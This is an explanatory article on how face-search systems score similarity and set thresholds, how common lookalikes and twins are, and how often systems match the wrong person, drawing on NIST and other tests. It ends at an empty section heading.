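# Lookalikes, false face matches and wrongful identification

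## How does a face search work, and what does a match score mean?

Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and estimates how alike they are. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check passports, and police use it to identify people in camera footage. A police officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, and the software compares it with a collection of pictures of known people, called the gallery. The software returns a candidate list of the gallery faces most like the probe, in order of similarity. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology.

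Face search software can rank the faces in a gallery by their similarity to the target's even when the target is not in the gallery. The top-ranked face then belongs to someone else, at worst a lookalike. A lookalike is a different person whose face a given system or human viewer would take for the target's. Some police forces have arrested lookalikes found this way.

Face recognition is about sixty years old. In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at the company Panoramic Research had people mark landmarks on each photograph by hand, and a computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the break with this method came in 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network (a program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers using examples) on 800 to 1,200 photographs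 of each of 4,030 people. Over the following decade, suppliers of face recognition largely replaced their hand-designed measurements with networks of this type.

### From a photograph to a ranked list

A present-day algorithm has three parts: a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator.

The detector finds the face in the picture, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to the size the network accepts, commonly 112 by 112 or 256 by 256 pixels. A phone photo is about 3,000 by 4,000. At the smaller size, pores and single hairs vanish, and often so do the scars and moles that a human examiner can use to tell identical twins apart. Examiners prefer large images because a mark that appears in one photograph but not the other can clear a suspect.

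The feature extractor is a neural network that passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers, called a template. During training, developers show the network varied photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They adjust it until two photographs of the same person give templates that lie close together and photographs of different people give templates that lie far apart, whatever the lighting, pose or age. Each layer's output is harder for a person to interpret than the one before, and nobody can identify a number in the final template that stands for a feature such as the nose.

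The comparator computes a similarity score from two templates, usually with simple arithmetic. In one common method, the software treats each template as a vector, scales them all to the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, if templates had only two numbers, a probe of (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against a gallery face of (0.8, 0.6), but only 0.6 against a gallery face of (1, 0). Real templates typically have hundreds of numbers, but are compared the same way. To run a search, the system computes a template for the probe, scores it against every stored gallery template and sorts the results.

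A face recognition system produces a similarity score because no two photographs of a face are identical, even two taken in the same minute. A system that required an exact match, as a password check does, would never recognise anybody. So the operator picks a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score is at or above it.

### One comparison or millions

At a passport gate, the traveller claims an identity, and the gate compares a live picture with the photograph in the document. It opens if the score reaches the threshold. The Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), calls this verification, or one-to-one matching. In a police search, which is one-to-many, nobody has claimed an identity, so the software compares the probe with everyone in the gallery.

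One-to-many search is harder than one-to-one comparison. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US standards institute that tests these systems, explains why. When the person in the probe is not in the gallery (a non-mated search), the algorithm has to give every face there a low score. When the person is in the gallery (a mated search), it has to give a low score to every face except one. A passport gate compares an impostor with one photograph, so there is one chance of a false match, while an officer's search of 12 million photographs has 12 million chances.

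One-to-many searches also differ in whether they use a threshold. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, uses "identification" only for searches in which a threshold supports an automated decision. Such a search may return nobody. In an "investigation", a threshold is optional because a person will review the candidates. Without one, the system lists the nearest faces in order, however low their scores, so it always returns somebody.

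Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, uses a made-up list of eight scores to show the difference a threshold makes. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to computer scientists (Grother, 2026), the scores start at 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and 0.707 and fall to 0.016. With no threshold, a reviewer gets all eight faces, including the one at 0.016, which barely resembles the probe. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the first face and leaves out the second, though its score is only slightly lower.

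Police searches usually have two settings, the length of the candidate list and the threshold, and agencies set them differently. The FBI's photo search returned between 2 and 50 candidates, according to *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A list of 50 people includes at least 49 who are not the person in the probe, and all 50 are wrong if that person is not in the gallery.

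### Where people run these searches

Face search is most familiar as a tool police use after a crime. In the UK, officers take a still from CCTV, a phone or social media and compare it with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. An operator checks the most similar faces before passing anything to the investigating officers.

For live cameras, the operators first draw up a watchlist, a gallery of people they want to find, and the system compares every passer-by with it. These systems need a threshold because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. POST reports that some British forces use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a score reaches the threshold, officers near the camera receive an alert and decide what to do.

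Face-search engines are open to the public. On PimEyes, one of the best known, a user uploads a picture and gets back similar faces from the open web, with links to the pages that show them, though only subscribers can open the links. Its chief executive said in 2022 that it had processed at most about 2.1 billion faces. Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, a guide by investigative journalists who use the tool, warns that the tool's results alone are never enough to establish that two pictures show the same person.

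### Counting errors in a gallery of ten

People often confuse three common error measures for face search. An example with a gallery of ten faces is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose the gallery holds one photograph each of ten people, and the system scores each comparison from 0 to 100. Ten strangers who are not in the gallery each have their picture searched. These ten non-mated searches produce a hundred comparisons, all between different people. Six of the comparisons score 60 or more. One stranger scores 84 and 71 against two members of the gallery, another scores 75 and 62, a third scores 66 and a fourth scores 61. The other six strangers score below 60 against everyone.

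Next, each of the ten members supplies a new photograph, for ten mated searches. The photographs score 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 87, 82, 78, 69 and 55 against the members' own gallery pictures. The 55 might come from a photograph taken in bad light. Suppose too that none of the new photographs scores 60 or more against anyone else's picture.

The false match rate, or FMR, is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate, or FPIR, is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one person at or above the threshold. The hit rate, which British reports call the true positive identification rate, is the share of mated searches that return the right person.

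| Threshold | FMR (of 100 comparisons) | FPIR (of 10 strangers) | Hit rate (of 10 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 40% | 90% |
| 70 | 3% | 20% | 80% |
| 80 | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Every column falls as the threshold rises, because raising the threshold can only remove faces from a list. It removes any face whose score is too low, whether that face belongs to a lookalike or to the right person in a poor photograph. To avoid all false matches in this example, an operator has to set the threshold above 84, the highest score any stranger reached, which loses at least four of the ten members.

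FMR and FPIR describe the same mistakes, but FMR is the rate per comparison and FPIR is the rate per search, so they can be very different. At a threshold of 80, the system errs in one comparison out of a hundred, but one stranger in ten gets a false match because each search makes ten comparisons. Anyone reading an error rate in a brochure needs to know which of the two it is. The result also depends on whom the testers compared. NIST measures FMR on pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, because almost any system would look good if it were tested on pairs as different as young women and old men.

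With no threshold, the search returns a full ranked list for each of the ten strangers, and every face on those lists is the wrong person. The hit rate then depends on how far down the list the reviewer reads. A longer list is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more innocent people.

The trade-off can disappear with good photographs, because the scores of mated and non-mated searches can separate completely, leaving a range of thresholds with no errors of either kind. The UK's National Physical Laboratory found such a range, from 3052 to 3981, when it tested an algorithm by the French company Idemia on a gallery of about 180,000 images (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). The system began to match strangers at lower thresholds and to miss people in the gallery at higher ones.

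Poor pictures narrow the gap between same-person and different-person scores. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on good mugshots and then searched with blurred and shrunken versions. In the worst case, the threshold correctly flagged fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. Degradation can also raise scores. Grother shows two different people scoring high in a comparison with an image of 32 by 24 pixels. A threshold that is right for passport photographs may therefore be badly wrong for a frame of shop footage.

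### Why 93 is not 93%

According to NIST, similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match, or non-match", but officers and reporters often read a score as the chance that the match is right.

Each developer chooses its own scale for match scores. Some use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100, others 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given number can change between two versions of the same product. Grother ran four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 one from the American firm Paravision gave 0.4118, both strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed, with scores of 2521 and 0.562, even though 0.562 is higher than Paravision's score.

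The same problem is harder to see in a score of 93 out of 100, because it looks like a percentage. Suppose a developer replaced every score on a 0-to-100 scale with ten times its square root, so that a 49 became a 70 and an 81 became a 90. The faces would stay in the same order, and once the developer adjusted the threshold to match, every search would return the same people as before. The system would be no better or worse at recognising anyone, but its higher scores would make matches seem much more certain. The "93 percent" behind one wrongful arrest in Florida probably went through a similar conversion, because the state's search system runs Idemia algorithms, according to the trade news site Biometric Update, and Idemia's scores in the British test ran into the thousands.

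A sounder way to read a score is to ask how often two different people score at least that high. In Grother's example, two different people would score as high as the two strong matches less than once in two million comparisons. They would score 2521 or higher in 48% of comparisons. This rate lets a reader compare algorithms that use unrelated scales.

A match score is still not the probability that the match is right. In the earlier gallery of ten, three scores were in the eighties, two from members (87 and 82) and one from a stranger (84). Every score in the eighties would be correct for a police unit whose suspects were always in the gallery, and wrong for a unit whose suspects were never in it. If the two sets of searches were pooled, two in three would be correct. The software and the scores are the same in all three cases, but the chance that the match is right ranges from zero to 100%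 because it depends on how often the person in the probe is in the gallery. As Pangelinan and colleagues point out, an investigator with surveillance footage cannot know that in advance.

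## How common are lookalikes in a large population?

The number of lookalikes a person has depends on who or what judges the likeness, and how strictly. A friend might mistake a stranger for that person, while a face search reports anyone whose photograph scores at or above the threshold. The share of people with a lookalike can therefore range from almost nobody to almost everybody.

Sami, Soleymani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins*, counted lookalikes among 15,455 unrelated people, made up of 5,295 volunteers, mostly students at West Virginia University, and 10,160 celebrities. They trained a neural network to score how alike two faces look, then compared every person with every other. They found that 39.8% of the people had at least one lookalike whose score reached the average for identical twins. When they raised the threshold to a score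 that only the most alike quarter of twin pairs reached, 228 people (1.5%) had one.

The choice of software can matter more than the threshold. The same researchers ran two face recognition programs on the 5,295 volunteers and set each program's threshold at its own average score for identical twins. A commercial program from Neurotechnology scored 16,274 comparisons between different people above its threshold. FaceNet, a neural network from Google, scored 97 above its own.

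In a 2005 study, Kosmerlj and colleagues tested an early face recognition system on two datasets. When the threshold let through 1% of comparisons between strangers, 97% of the people in one dataset and 99.99% in the other had at least one false match. When it let through 0.1%, almost nobody in one dataset had a false match, but 92% in the other still did.

People and software also differ in which strangers they rate as alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the ratings of 177 people and 10 face recognition networks on the same pairs of photographs. For pairs showing the same person, the ratings of people and networks agreed to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.27 (1 would be perfect agreement). For pairs showing different people, they disagreed strikingly. So the stranger whom a person's friends mistake for them may not be the one a face search returns.

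### The claim of one in a trillion

The best-known estimate is also the lowest. A University of Adelaide press text, *One in a trillion odds of having a real-life doppelganger* (2015), announced that new research had settled how rarely two people share "the exact same face". In that research, *Are human faces unique?*, Lucas and Henneberg (2015) looked for duplicates in a 1988 survey of 3,982 US military personnel.

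The survey team had measured each person by hand, to the nearest millimetre, with tapes, calipers and a device for locating the pupils. Lucas and Henneberg used eight of the measurements: the circumference, length and breadth of the head, the width across the cheekbones, the distance between the pupils, the length of the right ear, how far that ear sticks out, and the distance from ear to ear under the jaw. They counted two people as duplicates if their values were exactly the same.

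Lucas and Henneberg added one measurement at a time. Of the 1,774 men, 1,686 had the same distance under the jaw as somebody else. Adding cheekbone width left 908 men with a duplicate, and adding ear length left 122. After two more measurements, no duplicates remained. In the whole sample, seven measurements were always enough to rule out duplicates, whatever their order. They called a face without a duplicate "singular" in that sample, because showing that a face is unique would require checking everyone who might share it.

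To go beyond the sample, the researchers counted the possible combinations of measurements. Head circumference had a range of 127 millimetres, the distance under the jaw 138, and how far the ear sticks out, the smallest of the eight ranges, 27. Multiplied together, the ranges give about 55 trillion combinations. The researchers reduced this to 43 trillion because the measurements are correlated (long heads tend to be large), and took one divided by that number, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, as the probability of a duplicate.

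This is the chance that two people drawn at random have the same combination. Lucas (2016), in *Identification from images*, the thesis that includes the 2015 paper, compares it with the number of people on Earth and concludes that no two human beings have the same head and face measurements. That comparison is suited to judging whether one given person has a duplicate, not whether any two people match. The Christian Science Monitor's *How likely are you to meet your exact doppelgänger?* asked the odds that one of 7.4 billion people looks exactly like the reader. If the chance for each pair is one in a trillion, those odds are about 1 in 135.

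Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. If the chance that two people match exactly is one in 43 trillion, about 750,000 of those pairs would have the same measurements. Lucas and Henneberg's own figure therefore contradicts the claim that no two people have the same measurements.

In *Reply to Lucas & Henneberg*, Meester, Preneel and Wenmackers (2019) objected that crucial parts of Lucas and Henneberg's calculation were unsupported because the paper gave no probabilistic model from which its conclusions could follow. They also found a "troubling discrepancy" between the published findings and the popular summary.

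Dividing one by the number of possible combinations underestimates how often people match, because it treats every combination as equally likely. Head sizes cluster around the average, so ordinary values recur often. The paper's ranges allow 212,520 combinations of the three measurements on which 122 men had a duplicate. The men form about 1.57 million pairs, so the method predicts about 7 matching pairs, but 122 people with a duplicate require at least 61. Part of the gap arises because the ranges cover both sexes and the measurements are correlated, but clustering probably explains much of the rest.

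The allowance for correlation is also too small. At each step, the paper multiplies the full product of the ranges by the allowance for the newest measurement and drops the allowances for the earlier ones. Keeping all of them cuts the number of combinations from 43 trillion to about 0.2 trillion and raises the expected number of duplicate pairs in the world from 750,000 to about 150 million.

### Exact measurements and blurred photographs

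Even a correct version of this figure would have little bearing on face search, because nobody can measure a face in a photograph to the millimetre. A front view does not show the length or circumference of the head. In the border-control photographs that NIST uses in some of its tests, the eyes are 38 pixels apart on average. The pupils in the military survey were 63 millimetres apart on average, so one pixel covers about 1.7 millimetres of face, and an error of two pixels is more than 3 millimetres.

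The 2015 paper gives an example with an error of that size. If measurements can be off by 3 millimetres, a distance of 33 millimetres counts as a duplicate of anything from 30 to 36, so each measurement matches seven values instead of one. Over eight measurements, this multiplies the chance of a duplicate by 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, raising it from one in 43 trillion to about one in 7 million. Each person would then have about 1,100 duplicates among eight billion people.

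Lucas and Henneberg treat the accuracy of measurements from images as a separate question. They advise adding measurements if eight do not single a person out, but a poor photograph usually provides fewer. In the last study of the thesis, Lucas tried to identify people in images by their body proportions and found that the errors were as large as the natural differences between people. Face recognition software does not use measurements of this kind, but it also loses information when images are small. *How Unique Is a Face* (Balazia, Happy and colleagues, 2021) treats the uniqueness of a face as a quantity that can vary with image resolution, database size, age, gender and the way the software represents the face.

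### Expected lookalikes at a given threshold

Multiplying a face search system's false match rate (FMR) by the size of a population gives the number of lookalikes a person can expect in it. At one false match per million comparisons, a person can expect about 340 lookalikes among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

A group can be far smaller than that and still contain two people who match. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who developed the standard method of iris recognition, calls this the biometric birthday problem. A group of only 23 people has a better-than-even chance of including two who share a birthday, because it contains 253 pairs. Daugman's *Collision Avoidance on National and Global Scales* applies the same reasoning to false matches.

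A group of N people forms N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair matches with probability FMR, the chance that no pair matches is (1 − FMR) raised to the power N(N − 1)/2. Setting this equal to one half and solving for N gives approximately the square root of 1.386/FMR, where 1.386 is twice the natural logarithm of 2. At an FMR of one in a million, N is about 1,177. A group of that size forms 692,076 pairs, and the chance that none match is 0.999999 raised to that power, or about 0.5.

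| Chance that two different people match | Expected lookalikes of one person among 340 million | Group with an even chance of containing a matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | 38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 119 |
| 1 in a million | 340 | 1,177 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.34 | 37,229 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00034 | 1.2 million |

The last two columns measure different things. If the chance that two random people match is one in a million, a school of 1,177 pupils has a 50% chance of containing at least one matching pair, but a particular pupil has only about a 0.12% chance of matching anyone else there. Most people might therefore never meet their lookalike, even in a population where matching pairs are common.

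Face recognition now works better on good photographs than Daugman suggests when he treats one false match in 1,000 as good performance. In NIST's 2022 study of twins, the five leading algorithms failed to match only about 0.2% of pairs of mugshots of the same person at a threshold of one false match in 10,000. His point about large populations still holds at stricter thresholds. When India enrolled 1.3 billion people in its national identity programme, it had to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, to stop people claiming subsidies twice. At one false match per million comparisons, each face search of the full register would return about 1,300 strangers.

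*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes tests in which researchers enlarged real galleries from 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by about the same amount each time the gallery grew by the same factor.

### Twins and close relatives

There are at least as many lookalikes as identical twins. Identical twins account for 3 to 4 of every 1,000 births, so a country of 340 million has about one million, and possibly two million, people who were born with a lookalike.

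In NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) measured how often algorithms confuse twins, using 5,938 images of 698 pairs. Most of the pairs had posed for high-quality portraits at a twins festival, and the other 152 came from US immigration and travel photographs. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it matched one in 10,000 pairs of same-sex strangers in a collection of mugshots, then applied that threshold to the twins.

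The five algorithms that were most accurate on mugshots wrongly matched 99.5% to 99.6% of identical-twin comparisons. For fraternal twins, who share half their genes, the rate was 78% to 85% when the twins were of the same sex and 3% to 16% when they were a brother and a sister. A few algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but they were very inaccurate in general and also failed to match photographs of the same person. Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were no better at telling twins apart. Raising the match threshold enough to separate twins would make the software reject so many genuine matches that it would be useless.

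The figures for fraternal twins are based on fewer photographs, since identical twins account for 90.5% of the festival images, same-sex fraternal twins for 6.7% and brother-and-sister pairs for 2.8%. About 85% of the festival participants described themselves as white. Twins' similarity scores fell with age, but even the older same-sex pairs usually scored above the threshold.

A threshold chosen specially for twins helps somewhat. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026), Zang, Wu and colleagues collected web photographs of 80 sets of celebrity identical twins and formed 21,120 pairs, half showing one person twice and half showing both twins. They tuned the threshold on some sets and tested it on others. Twelve recent networks classified 73% to 77% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. For the network they examined most closely, accuracy was between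 50% and 60% for seven sets of twins and 90% or more for 17.

The same paper shows why software does so badly with twins whom a careful viewer could tell apart. In 43 of the 80 sets, one twin had a distinguishing skin mark. In three sets, the mark was visible even at the 112 by 112 pixels that the network receives, but the scores hardly changed when the researchers erased it. One likely reason is that developers often mirror photographs during training, so a mole can appear on either cheek and the network learns to ignore its position. Another is that twins make up well under 1% of the people in training sets. The researchers retrained a network without mirroring and got 78.6%, which was not a significant improvement.

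The little evidence available suggests that relatives other than twins are a weaker source of lookalikes. When Sami and colleagues compared everyone in their collection of twins and family members, 761 comparisons between twins scored above the average for identical twins in the commercial program. So did 199 comparisons between unrelated people, but only one between a mother and child. Ordinary brothers share as many genes as fraternal twins do, but they differ in age, and NIST's study did not include them.

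### Unrelated people picked for their likeness

For decades the Canadian photographer François Brunelle has searched for unrelated people who look alike. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues published a study of 32 of his pairs in *Cell Reports*. They ran the photographs through three face recognition algorithms, and all three grouped the two people together in 16 of the pairs. In nine of those 16 pairs, the two people also had similar genetic variants. The team called these nine "ultra" lookalikes, according to Biometric Update's *Some people really do have doppelgangers*.

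The study is good evidence that some unrelated people look alike partly because of their genes, and not only because of lighting or haircut. It cannot show how common such people are, because Brunelle chose the pairs for their likeness and nobody knows how many people he would have had to consider at random to find them. The figure of 16 out of 32 describes how often three programs agreed with his judgment, not the frequency of lookalikes.

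The larger datasets of doppelgängers have the same limit. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) used 400 pairs, half male and half female, found by searching the web for words such as "lookalikes". Most of the pictures were of celebrities. In an earlier test, face recognition systems matched about 30% of these pairs at a threshold where they matched 0.1% of random pairs. The systems were therefore about 300 times as likely to falsely match these lookalikes as random pairs, although they still told most of the lookalikes apart.

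Other researchers had built similar sets. Deng and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick 3,000 pairs of similar-looking strangers from a standard test collection, and the accuracy of several systems fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points on these pairs. Singh and colleagues assembled 4,440 pairs of images of disguised people and impersonators. With the threshold set to accept only 0.1% of the impersonators, the best algorithms recognised the right person about 55% of the time.

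Rathgeb and colleagues also found that the templates hold more information about lookalikes than the similarity score does. They subtracted one template from the other and trained a second program on the full list of differences instead of the score. To get enough training data, they made artificial lookalikes by blending photographs of two people. The second program misclassified about 2.7% of real lookalikes and about 2.7% of true matches.

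These datasets are more like the results of a face search than random pairs are, because a search also selects faces for their similarity.

### Why the average misleads

The figure of 340 lookalikes at one false match per million assumes that any two people are equally likely to match, but most false matches are between people of the same sex, similar age and shared ancestry. How this affects the figure depends on which pairs the tester used to measure the rate.

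Suppose that 2% of the population, or 6.8 million people, share a given person's sex, broad age group and ancestry, and that all of that person's lookalikes are among them. If the rate of one in a million is an average over all pairs of people in the country, the person still has 340 lookalikes, but the rate within the group is one in 20,000. Among about 170 people from that group, there is an even chance that at least two match, whereas the average rate would suggest that this takes 1,177 people. If the tester instead measured one in a million on pairs within such groups, as NIST does when it pairs people by sex, age and ethnicity, the person has only about 7 lookalikes in the whole country, rather than 340. A single average also doesn't show how rates differ between demographic groups.

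The makeup of the gallery matters for the same reason. A mugshot collection contains mostly men, many of them young, so it includes more people similar to a young man than a random sample of the same size would. A gallery drawn from one town may also include relatives who look like him, such as a brother.

People may also differ in how many lookalikes they have. If one person in ten had 3,100 and the other nine had 33 each, the average would still be about 340. Daugman and Downing (2015), in *Searching for doppelgängers*, point out that in that case a similarity score means little unless we know whether its subject tends to have many doppelgängers or few. They tested this for irises by comparing each of 316,250 eyes with hundreds of thousands of others, and found that less than 1% departed noticeably from the common pattern. Daugman expects faces to be less distinctive than irises, because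 everyone's eyes, nose and mouth are in much the same places and the two halves of a face largely repeat each other, which leaves less room for chance differences.

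## How often do face recognition systems match the wrong person?

How often a face recognition system matches the wrong person depends partly on the threshold set for a match. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. When the photographs searched did not include the person, the software returned someone else in 33% of searches at one threshold and in none at a higher one. The false match rate also rises with the number of photographs searched, and it varies with the quality of the photograph and the sex, age and ancestry of the person in it.

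### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose a system compares a probe with N faces, none of which belongs to the person in the probe. Each comparison has a chance FMR of a false match, so it has a chance 1 − FMR of avoiding one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid one is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. In every other case the search returns at least one stranger, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

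FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

For the earlier gallery of ten at a threshold of 80, the formula gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The actual count was one stranger in ten.

FPIR is close to N × FMR as long as N × FMR is far below 1. NIST notes that a gallery ten times as large therefore makes a false match about ten times as likely, unless the operator raises the threshold.

| Chance of a false match per comparison | Gallery of 10,000 | Gallery of 1 million | Gallery of 12 million |
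|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 in 4 billion | 0.00025% | 0.025% | 0.3% |

A system that makes one false match per million comparisons returns an average of 12 strangers when it searches 12 million faces. For only three in a thousand such searches to return a false match, the system can make no more than one false match per 4 billion comparisons.

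A small gallery reduces false matches, but the total also depends on the number of searches. NIST gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with software set to one false match per million comparisons. One honest visitor in 2,000 would match a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to give a false match, which is not true of real galleries. At a threshold of 60 in the gallery of ten, 6% of comparisons gave false matches, so the formula predicts that 46% of strangers would have at least one. Only 40% did, because two of the strangers matched two members each. When false matches are concentrated on a few people, fewer searches produce a false match than the formula predicts, but those people get more of the errors.

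Using an average false match rate causes larger errors when a gallery has unequal numbers of women and men. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and a woman with a man never. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then returns a stranger 18% of the time, and a search for a man 0.8% of the time. Averaging the two rates and applying the formula to all 100,000 faces would predict 40% for everybody. If the gallery held 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the same software would return a stranger in 55% of these searches for women and 0.2% for men.

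The repair is to give each group its own term. For a probe from group i, with n₁ gallery faces from group 1, n₂ from group 2 and so on, the formula becomes

FPIR for group i = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

where FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1.

Some search systems do not fit even this version, because they do more than make N separate comparisons and sort the results. Some developers adjust the scores to the gallery, raising the score of a face that stands out from the rest and lowering the others. In NIST's illustration, the top score rises from 9.810 to 10.000 while the runner-up falls from 6.626 to 5.026. The same two photographs can therefore get different scores in different galleries. Other developers index the gallery, for example as a graph that links similar faces, and compare the probe with only part of it. For some algorithms,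 FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A buyer cannot predict the errors of such a system from its one-to-one results and has to test the search itself.

### NIST's search of 12 million mugshots

NIST runs such tests continuously on algorithms that developers submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) drew on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, lists more recent test sets. The largest searches mugshots against a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Others search galleries of 1.6 million using webcam pictures, profile views, border photographs or airport kiosk pictures. Two more test ageing, with photographs taken at least 10 or 12 years apart.

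To compare algorithms fairly, the testers hold the rate of false positives constant and measure the misses. In the 12 million test, they set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a stranger. They then count how often a search for someone who is in the database fails to return that person. When Neurotechnology wrote its page, the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the time, or about once in 830 searches, and Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65% of the time. With no threshold, Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.13% of searches for people in the database, so in at least four-fifths of its misses the right person was at the top of the list but scored below the threshold.

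Misses have become rarer. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia led on the 12 million gallery in February 2023, with 99.88% of searches correct. By April 2025 the Japanese company NEC had cut the miss rate to 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. That is one miss in about 1,400 searches, if NIST had kept the false positive setting at 0.3%. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for four leading developers at a stricter false positive setting of 0.1%, without naming the gallery.

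In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry when searching border photographs against visa pictures. The press release gives no miss rate, but ranking first on the same test implies one no higher than NEC's.

Grother examined the highest-scoring false matches in NIST's tests on the mugshot collection and found that the causes included twins, siblings and clerical mistakes in which one person was on file under two identities. A system that links the two files is right, but the test scores it as wrong. The leading algorithms may therefore make somewhat fewer errors than NIST counts.

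These results apply to photos of well-lit people facing a camera at a police station. They also depend on a threshold that many police searches do not use.

### What poor photographs do

Grother tested the technology on himself by putting a 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with later pictures. Around 2023, 15 algorithms ranked him first with a high score from photographs in which he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or had turned his head by 60 degrees. In 2026, ten algorithms did the same with his head in full profile, and with his face tilted 55 degrees up or down. They still had trouble with a few pictures. With one, only a single algorithm found him, at rank 15, and with another he was not among the first 50 candidates. These tests used one man's face, so they don't measure how well the algorithms work in general, but a decade earlier a search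 with a profile view would have had almost no chance of success.

Grother says a face recognition search succeeds "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the picture and its quality problems are limited. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

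Bad pictures mainly cause misses, because a blurred or dark image of someone looks less like their mugshot, but they can also cause false matches. Grother shows that, at a fixed threshold, both the false match rate and the miss rate rise as the head turns away from the camera. Very small pictures, such as his example of 32 by 24 pixels, can also raise the similarity scores between strangers, probably because the network has little to compare except what the pictures have in common, such as a pose or a blur. He advises keeping such pictures out of the network altogether.

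Most tests do not show how often face recognition systems match the wrong person in police work. Even in the National Physical Laboratory's test, in which every face was in focus, staff had to mark the eyes by hand in 28 pictures, either because the software had failed to find the eyes or because a small face in the background had caused a false recognition.

### One threshold, different error rates

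A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the probe image. If pairs of strangers from one group tend to score higher than pairs from another, more of them will reach that threshold.

A small difference in scores between groups can cause a large difference in false matches. Suppose scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and one pair in 100,000 from group A reaches the threshold. If group B's scores have the same spread but average one standard deviation higher, about one pair in 1,800 reaches it, 55 times as many. Most pairs in both groups still score far below the threshold.

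NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces such shifts mainly to training. If a developer's collection contains few faces from a group, the network gets little training in telling them apart. Developers also do not usually train a network to equalize its false match rates across groups. NIST finds these differences even in well-controlled portraits. It rejects a criticism by Canmetin and colleagues that its images are too good to reveal the errors of real deployments. NIST says poor pictures could widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm.

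Miss rates differ much less between groups than false match rates do. Misses depend heavily on how the photo is taken, since a camera may underexpose dark skin or photograph a short person from too steep an angle above.

In a 2019 report, NIST found more false matches among women than men, among East Asian and African people than Europeans, and among the old and the very young than people of other ages. Some algorithms from Asian developers and some one-to-many algorithms were exceptions. Because the size of the gaps varied widely between algorithms, NIST advised users to "know your algorithm".

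Some newer software still makes false matches far more often for some groups than others. One recent one-to-one algorithm, from the Slovak company Innovatrics, gave a false match for about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the rate was one in 200 for the youngest Kenyan women and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At that last rate, most searches of a gallery of a few hundred older Nigerian women would return a wrong match.

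### The gallery behind the factor of 200

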